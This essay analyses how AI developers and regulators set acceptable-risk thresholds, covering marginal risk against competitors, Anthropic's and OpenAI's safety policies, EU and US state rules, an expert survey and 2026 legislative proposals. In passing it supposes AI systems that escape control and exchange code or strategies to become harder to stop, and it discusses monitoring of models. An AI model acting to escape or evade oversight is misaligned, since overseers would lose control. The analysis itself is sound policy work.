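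On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that the threshold had been met. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The documentation for its newest released model, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

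The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Including expected doublings was a good idea, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the speed-up is months old. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't describe because of redactions.

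In this case Anthropic set the criterion before the finding and applied it even though investors were reading the prospectus for risks, which counts in the company's favour. This matters less than it would have under the old policy, because crossing the threshold no longer stops anything automatically. Zinner describes the company's own plans for this stage, which include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and models. Anthropic also has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

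Even so, on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. He said the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its promise to suspend training automatically when safeguards weren't ready. The pause covers releases but not training, and it looks like a response to that month's circumstances rather than the result of a limit the company had set in advance.

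## Is a threshold fixed if it is measured against what others have released?

A developer can set a relative limit before it tests its safeguards. It might promise, for example, that no new model will be more than 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already on the market. The rule is fixed, but the risk it permits rises whenever someone releases a riskier model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this practice, explicitly or implicitly: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

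### Added to what?

The baseline for marginal risk can be a world without AI (or with only the AI of some earlier date), human performance on the same task, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example, with its safeguards on, leaves a total of five expected deaths a year:

| Baseline | Expected deaths a year under the baseline | Added by the new assistant |
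|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1 | 4 |
| The developer's previous assistant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| A competitor's assistant with weaker safeguards | 8 | none |

With a limit of two added deaths a year, the developer must withhold the assistant if the baseline is a world without AI, but can release it under either of the other baselines. A developer that hasn't named its baseline can therefore choose one after seeing the test results, even if it published the limit a year earlier.

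Human performance is harder to put in the table because it measures skill rather than harm. A model that explains laboratory methods no better than a graduate student adds nothing by this measure, even though millions of people can use the model and few would-be attackers know a graduate student who will answer their questions for hours.

Some risks have no baseline in a world without AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control over an AI system is one of them, so all of that risk counts as added. The same risk could look small if it were measured against other companies' models.

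Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. Koessler and colleagues add that a baseline with current AI is itself ambiguous, because it may or may not include the company's own models. If it does, a developer can raise its own limit. It could release an assistant that causes 1.5 more deaths than its last one, then another that causes 1.5 more than that, and stay below two additional deaths each time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this practice for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "a slippery slope, and bad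 risk management policy".

### Ten releases at 10%

A limit of 10% above the market lets risk grow with each release, even if every company complies. Suppose the most dangerous assistant available causes five expected deaths a year, and attackers always use the most dangerous one. The limit allows the next release to cause 5.5 and the one after that 6.05. It allows the tenth to cause 13, because ten increases of 10% multiply the original figure by about 2.6. If five companies each release two models a year and always use the full allowance, expected annual deaths reach 13 after one year and 87 after three.

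Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the permitted increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release could add half a death a year instead of 10%, the figure would be 10 after ten releases and 20 after thirty. The figure would grow much more slowly, but it would still have no upper limit.

Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which every model looks safe by comparison while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies named above belong, acknowledges the problem in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and calls it "risk creep".

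The permitted risk can also jump. One careless company could release a model that causes 50 expected deaths a year, and the 10% rule would then allow every other company 55. The French GAMAB rule for railways avoids this because its limit tightens over time. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

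### The case for looking at other companies

A relative limit makes the most sense when a dangerous model is already free to download and nobody can recall it. If a company's new model gives attackers nothing beyond what that one does, holding it back prevents no attacks and deprives users of its benefits.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. A developer can test how much better people do at a task with its model than with a search engine, without knowing how many people want to commit an attack. For risks that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer thresholds for the increase in risk.

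The Forum objects to fixed standards mainly because of competition. A company that kept to a standard from 2023 could fall behind others with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to sustain it unless the whole industry adopted it. The threat can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the danger could increase, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this was the company's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

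This argument goes well beyond the case of the free download, because it justifies releasing a model that does add risk on the grounds that the company does more good by being at the frontier. Any company can believe that about itself. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

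### Does a second unsafe model add nothing?

To lower its safeguards without increasing total risk, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that attackers would do no more harm with two poorly protected models than with one. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this.

Companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and know less about anyone else's. They may have only a competitor's press release and some tests that aren't comparable with their own. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Errors tend to favour the company making the comparison. If it overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards,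 it concludes that it can spend less on its own safeguards.

Even a correct comparison with released models may miss some added risk. An attacker might not know that the riskier model exists, or might find it too much trouble to run an open-weight model on their own computers. If a better-known company weakens its filters, it helps an attacker who would otherwise have failed. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths, for example using one to plan an attack and another to write code.

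The reasoning fails more obviously for accidents. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users gives bad health advice that kills one user in a million each year, or ten people. A company with 90 million users sees this and relaxes its own safeguards to the same standard. Its chatbot is no more dangerous per user than the competitor's, but it kills another 90 people a year. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues suggest that two models, each with a 1% chance of causing it, could double the probability compared with one, and that models which escaped might exchange code or strategies and become harder to stop.

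Marginal risk can also be small because the background risk is already high. Suppose, as in an exchange about the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, that three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%, so each can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. All three would pass a marginal risk limit of five points. If the other two posed no risk, the third would add 80 points and fail, although its own risk would be unchanged.

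Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible. An AI company that recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards would be in a particularly poor position, because it couldn't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

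### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires for that capability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
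- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The condition on overall risk is the most important, and should rule out some uses of the clause. The clause covers models that another company has developed but not released. Such a model gives outside attackers nothing unless somebody steals it, so OpenAI could hardly relax its filters on that basis. But OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully", and a company that treated each 10% increase as not meaningful could go through the whole sequence from 5 expected deaths to 13.

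A requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is weak by itself. If OpenAI's filters failed in 0.5% of attempts and a competitor's failed in 10%, OpenAI could let its failure rate rise to 9% and still meet the requirement. The duty to acknowledge the change is more useful, because outsiders would at least know when to ask how the change had affected the risk.

The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI promised to revise it, so the clause may not last in this form.

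### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another company had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

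That clause disappeared in the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic no longer needed permission to fall short of its requirements, because it had turned the strictest of them into recommendations for the whole industry. In the version in effect from July 2026, competitors' conduct instead determines when the company has promised to delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
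| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic declared met in November 2026. The table leaves a large gap: neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has a close rival and at least one frontier company can't make a strong argument for safety. This may well be the most likely situation, and it is also where total risk is highest.

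If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison mattered, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's outside trust must both approve the report.

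In a commentary, thezvi reads the policy as a decision to keep up with competitors even when a release would be unsafe. Anthropic is still free to pause in other circumstances, as it did with releases at the end of November. Its duty to report absolute risk also improves on only comparing its risk with competitors'. If Anthropic reported a risk of 5 one year and 13 the next, readers could see the increase even though the risk from every release had looked small compared with its competitors'.

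### Pinning the baseline and capping the total

The simplest way to stop the baseline from moving is to give it a date. Anthropic does this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". A competitor's release in 2026 doesn't change that baseline. But the date applies to the capability threshold, not to the residual risk.

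A dated baseline can hold AI fixed while everything else changes. A developer can ask how many people would die this year with today's vaccines and attackers, but with only the AI of 2023. This addresses the Forum's point that threats also change for reasons other than AI. The question becomes harder to answer over time, because a study needs participants who work without newer AI, and by 2030 few people may remember how to do that.

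Even if the baseline date is fixed, the risks from different companies can add up. If ten companies are each allowed to add two accidental deaths a year to the 2023 level, the total can rise by 20 a year. Limiting the total requires an absolute ceiling. Suppose the market starts at 5 expected deaths a year, each release is allowed to raise the current total by 10%, and the ceiling is 7. Three releases bring the total to about 6.7, and a fourth can't use its full allowance because that would bring it to 7.3.

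A careful company can exceed a ceiling on the total because of what its competitors have released. If an existing open-weight model already brings the total to 8, a new assistant would be over the ceiling even if it added nothing. The developer could write an exception in advance for models that don't raise the total, but should have to show that attackers already know about the other model, can easily use it and would gain nothing from having both. The exception shouldn't cover accidents, because they increase with the number of users.

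The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open and calls for common practice. One approach it suggests is for developers to keep their safety standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline and to share enough about their safeguards to allow comparison. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest and reduce the guesswork that Williams and colleagues describe. But the standard would weaken if the whole industry weakened its safeguards.

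Alaga and Chen want developers to be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Someone therefore has to set a limit on combined risk, and a comparison with the latest release can't provide that limit.

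## Who sets the threshold under current laws and proposals?

Developers mostly set the threshold themselves for now. The European Union, California and New York all have rules for frontier AI, but none specifies how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to write acceptance criteria before they release a model, while the two American laws mainly require them to publish their methods. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI both called for stronger common rules, but neither gave a figure for acceptable risk.

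### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, take advice from trusted outsiders such as their home governments, and publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds.

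This promise puts the threshold first, because a company has to compare its residual risk with a limit it has already defined. But as Koessler and colleagues note, signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards, the setting in which the model is used, or other factors.

Most companies defined their thresholds by capabilities, which fit the promise badly. A filter may stop a model from guiding a novice through making a pathogen, but the underlying model still has the ability, so it stays over the threshold however good the filter is. The company must then decide whether its mitigations are "adequate", a word the commitments don't define.

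Governments at the summit said in their own statement that they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". These thresholds apply to inherent risk, so they wouldn't limit the residual risk.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic" (large-scale) risks and mitigate them in proportion to the severity and probability of the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that risk thresholds could ensure this proportionality, but the Act contains none.

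The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a developer takes these steps:

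1. It writes a framework that includes its criteria for accepting risk, and justifies them. For four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation) the criteria must include risk tiers. The developer has to define the tiers by capabilities and make them measurable. It may add risk estimates.
2. It describes in outline which safeguards it would need at each tier.
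3. It assesses the model and applies the criteria, with a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risk again where necessary.

The developer must have the framework ready before the model goes on the market. For each of the four risks, the framework must include at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. In the earlier worked example, which ranked models by the hardest laboratory task they could plan, a developer whose best model could plan task B would have to define a higher tier, such as one for task C, and outline its safeguards before any of the developer's models could plan C.

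The code requires developers to set criteria in advance but lets them choose how strict those criteria are. Two signatories could allow very different amounts of residual risk at the same tier, and neither has to express that amount as a likelihood and severity. Each developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but nobody else has defined "acceptable" for it. A developer can also update its framework if it records what it changed and why.

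The safety margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. The code doesn't set its size. Suppose a developer's limit is two expected deaths a year and its estimate is 1.5. Adding a 20% margin raises the estimate to 1.8, so the developer can release the model, but a 50% margin raises it to 2.25, which is over the limit. A developer that picks the margin after seeing the estimate can still largely decide whether the model passes, which the criteria were supposed to prevent.

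The EU's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model. In the report, the developer must justify its finding that the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 repeats both requirements. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require further mitigations, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator can therefore challenge a developer's limit, although it doesn't set it.

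The Act also sets no acceptable level of risk for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. As Koessler and colleagues point out, it requires that these systems' residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations based on the results, and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model.

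A developer can hardly describe this without having some capability thresholds. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to say beforehand what would make a mitigation adequate. The developer could write that a committee considers all the evidence and decides, and the committee could then choose an acceptable level of risk after reading the test results.

SB 53 does define a catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this is precise about severity but not about likelihood. The law also doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that poses such a risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a developer breaks its own framework.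 But a developer may rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that the law enforces. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that developers will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

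Lawmakers in both states had earlier tried to ban the release of some models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's current law. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

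A ban on "unreasonable" risk would have moved the decision to the courts, usually after a release or an accident. A judge would probably have considered how likely and severe the harm was and what a further safeguard would have cost, much as the English court did in the 1949 mining case behind ALARP. The developer couldn't have changed the limit itself, but it would have had no stated threshold to consult.

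| Instrument | Who sets the criterion | What the developer has to provide | Must the criterion for residual risk come before the assessment of safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Developer, with outside advice | Thresholds for intolerable risk, in any measure | Yes |
| EU code of practice, 2025 (voluntary, but backed by the AI Act) | Developer; the AI Office can object | Measurable tiers, acceptance criteria and a safety margin | Yes, though the developer may revise it |
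| California, SB 53 | Developer | A description of its capability thresholds and how it reviews mitigations | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Developer | Largely the same as in California | No |

### Why a company's limit may differ from society's

In a 2012 paper, Abrahamsen and Aven examined who should define risk acceptance criteria, drawing on Norway's offshore industry, where operators set their own. They used expected utility theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability and its value to the decision-maker. A company and society value the outcomes differently because an accident also harms people outside the company. Abrahamsen and Aven concluded that authorities should set the criteria, if criteria are used at all.

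Suppose, for illustration, that a release would earn a developer $50 million. A catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, but the developer would lose only $10 billion, because that is all it has.

- The developer breaks even at a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe ($50 million ÷ $10 billion).
- If nobody else benefits from the release, society breaks even at 1 in 2,000 ($50 million ÷ $100 billion).

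A developer that followed its own interest would set a limit ten times too loose. But if users gained another $450 million, society's total benefit would be $500 million, and society would also break even at 1 in 200. If users gained even more, the developer's limit would be too strict. The argument therefore shows that a company's limit will match society's only by luck, not that it will always be too loose. It also leaves out whether the people who benefit are the people at risk.

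Koessler and colleagues similarly call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", while encouraging companies to experiment with thresholds now. They observe that any type of criterion reflects an ethical view, which the people choosing it rarely state. For instance, a limit on total deaths reflects a concern for general welfare, while a limit on the danger to any one person has more to do with fairness. A regulator can ask the public about such choices, as US nuclear regulators did in 1983.

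The usual argument for letting developers set the threshold is that they know most about their models. The US government's *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that organisations define their own "risk tolerances", though Koessler and colleagues say it gives little guidance on how. Knowledge of the model matters much more for estimating its risk than for deciding how many deaths a year people should have to accept. A regulator could set that figure without seeing the model, and would need the developer's knowledge only to check whether the model met it.

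### What experts prefer

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on this question in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 268 people from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside that network. Of these 379 people, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

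| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be verifiable by external actors | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

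The last statement had the lowest score of all 98. The experts also rejected letting companies set thresholds alone until governments take over, which is close to how the American state laws work today. They were less supportive of governments acting alone than Abrahamsen and Aven or Koessler and colleagues might have hoped. The most popular of the survey's five options was panels of several stakeholders, followed by governments and companies together.

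A panel would make it harder for any one party to choose a convenient limit. It could also take a long time to agree, and it might settle on words such as "adequate" because every member can accept them. The survey didn't test how a panel should resolve a dispute, for example between a developer that wants a limit of five expected deaths a year and a patients' group that wants a limit of one.

The experts mostly wanted several types of threshold for different purposes. They opposed a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67), and about 10% said they didn't know. When asked whether thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share of neutral answers in the survey. People who accept thresholds in principle may therefore still be undecided about the numerical limits that most calculations in this field depend on.

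Private-sector experts were less supportive than other experts of the statement that developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds (an average score of −0.08 against 0.70). They were also less supportive of requiring developers to tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

When asked who should provide input, the experts gave the most support to academic and research institutions and the least to the general public. Of the nine ways to justify a risk threshold, basing it on people's preferences was also the least popular. These answers fit poorly with the view that acceptable risk is a question of values, on which researchers have no special authority.

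Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation with 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight public consultation. One objected to thresholds based on risk because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The survey is a useful record of informed opinion, but it is limited as evidence for using thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether thresholds are the right tool, and they acknowledge that this omission may have implied that thresholds are. They also defined a threshold as a "predefined point" above which a developer needs more mitigations, so their definition already assumed that the threshold is set first. The survey took place before the EU code or either state law existed.

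### A standards body run by the companies

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

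The joint safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali news report. The companies were still discussing whether the body should also test models itself. One reason it might is that the US government's centre for AI standards may lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models.

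To make the promises testable, the body would have to settle much of what they leave open. For example, it would have to decide what counts as sufficient before it could test whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Its staff could decide this before any model was waiting for release, and a common standard would reduce companies' fear of falling behind a less careful competitor.

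But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and has to approve most changes to its rules. The three AI companies planned to create their body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the companies also control its board, they will still be setting their own limit, which is the arrangement that Schuett and colleagues' experts liked least.

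In the "Paris call for AI safety and security", six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to develop technical standards together and follow them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and that it wasn't clear how anybody would enforce the promises.

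### From an evaluator's finding to a government's veto

Anthropic made two sets of legislative proposals in 2026, and they give the decision to different people.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed that large developers assess the risk that remains after safeguards in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review each report and state whether it agreed. A developer's own published framework would have to explain how the company evaluates risks and makes decisions, but not what level of risk is acceptable.

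Anthropic then offered several options for stopping dangerous models. Under one, a government agency could act if the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

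With that restriction, the threshold would depend on what an evaluator means by "significant". Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and evaluators disagree about whether that is significant. If the developer hires one who thinks it isn't, and doesn't call the risk significant in its own report, the agency can't act on the risk, even if the agency's experts consider it significant. Evaluators would also make this judgement after seeing how well the safeguards work, so they would assess mitigations before setting the threshold.

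Anthropic anticipated part of this problem when it warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but two developers with equally risky models could still get different answers. Defining "significant risk" in the law would deal with both problems.

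The second set came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out "an early outline" of legislation based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises them as follows:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess risk when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release.
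- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party that it licenses, would test and audit the models. Authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use, under clear procedures, if it posed a risk that society couldn't accept.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- **A waiting period.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The agency could extend the wait.
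- **Standards that rise with capability.** If a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards, authorities could stop its training or deployment.

This goes further than the June framework, because the authorities could stop training as well as deployment. The fifth principle is also a legal version of Campos and colleagues' recommendation to pair capabilities with safeguards. Lawmakers could write those pairs before anybody trained the model. They would still have to decide how much risk the pairs should allow, because neither the phrase "a risk that society couldn't accept" nor the idea of matching standards specifies how much.

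Amodei specifies how long the waiting period would last, which makes it the easiest of the five to check. It would also give a regulator time to study a model before the developer builds on it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic planned to try a voluntary 14-day version, considerably shorter than the one it wants in law.

Amodei would keep existing liability for damage, even for companies that comply with the new rules, and let states go further than federal law in most areas. Liability narrows the gap that Abrahamsen and Aven identified between a company's interest and society's. If the developer in the example above expected to pay $40 billion for a catastrophe instead of $10 billion, it would break even at a catastrophe risk of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 200. Liability has no further effect beyond the amount the company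 can pay, so it works least well for the largest harms.

thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. The same question applies to the power to block a model. An agency could publish its standard before the first case or develop one case by case, and companies would have much less idea what they had to meet under the second arrangement.

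### Limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared standards based on two principles. The first is a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. This limit could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is a series of capability thresholds. A developer could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards.

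Both principles restrict capability first, and the developer has to prove its safeguards before crossing a threshold. But the acceptable level of risk again depends on what counts as "sufficient", and OpenAI says that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". The overall limit also rises as confidence in mitigations grows. If the people who judge that confidence work for the companies that want to go further, the limit may not constrain development for long.

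For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to concentrate on whether humans can monitor what a model is doing. To measure capability it suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A token is a word or part of a word. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. A threshold would therefore be a perplexity that a model may not go below until its developer has shown that the safeguards are good enough.

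If several companies share perplexity as a measure, they need to account for differences in how their software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total log-probability of −200. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 4.7, although the models predict the passage equally well. The companies could correct for this by measuring per character and agreeing on which text to use.

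Perplexity has other problems that are harder to correct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by InfoCom. OpenAI published its models' scores over time, but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity is also only indirectly related to harm. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help someone build a weapon, depending on their training data.

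The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki had argued earlier in the autumn for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist. In a further essay on 22 November, he called for shared measures of progress and of how well developers can monitor their models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces OpenAI's proposal to that essay.

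OpenAI says "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and added that "the details will matter a lot". OpenAI's proposal doesn't explain how society would answer. InfoCom notes that it leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. Without those answers, the companies that write the shared standards would in practice decide the limits.

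Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to decide instead. They have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Schuett and colleagues call a limit of this kind a red line, because it rules out a capability whatever the safeguards. A developer couldn't use good test results to win an exemption, so the order of assessment would no longer matter. Congress would still have to define the systems that Casar describes as "too powerful for humans to control", and a regulator would need a way to recognise one before a company finished building it.

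## How does the order change what a claim of compliance means?

When a company says a release complied with its safety rules, it may mean that the remaining risk is below a stated level. It may also mean only that staff followed the company's policy, or that the people responsible judged the safeguards adequate. Setting the criterion before testing makes any of these claims easier to disprove, so outsiders learn more when a claim holds up. In early 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what one of OpenAI's safety rules required, and OpenAI had published its explanation only on the day it released the model.

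### What could prove each claim wrong

| Claim | What would refute it | What an outside auditor could check | What remains opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk is below a stated level | A sound estimate above that level | The data, the calculation and the date of the limit | Inputs nobody can measure well, such as the number of attackers, and whether the level is right |
| Staff followed the company's policy | Proof that they skipped a required step | Test logs, minutes and the version of the policy in force | What an unclear step required |
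| The people responsible judged the safeguards adequate | Proof that they never made that judgement | Who decided, what evidence they saw and whether anyone dissented | Whether the safeguards really were adequate |

Events can also refute a claim about the level of risk, but only if the harm is fairly common. Suppose a developer claims that bad health advice from its chatbot causes at most two deaths a year on average. If that is true and the deaths are independent, seven or more deaths would occur in only about one year in 220, so a count of seven would be strong evidence against the claim. A limit of one added attack in 10,000 years is too low to check this way.

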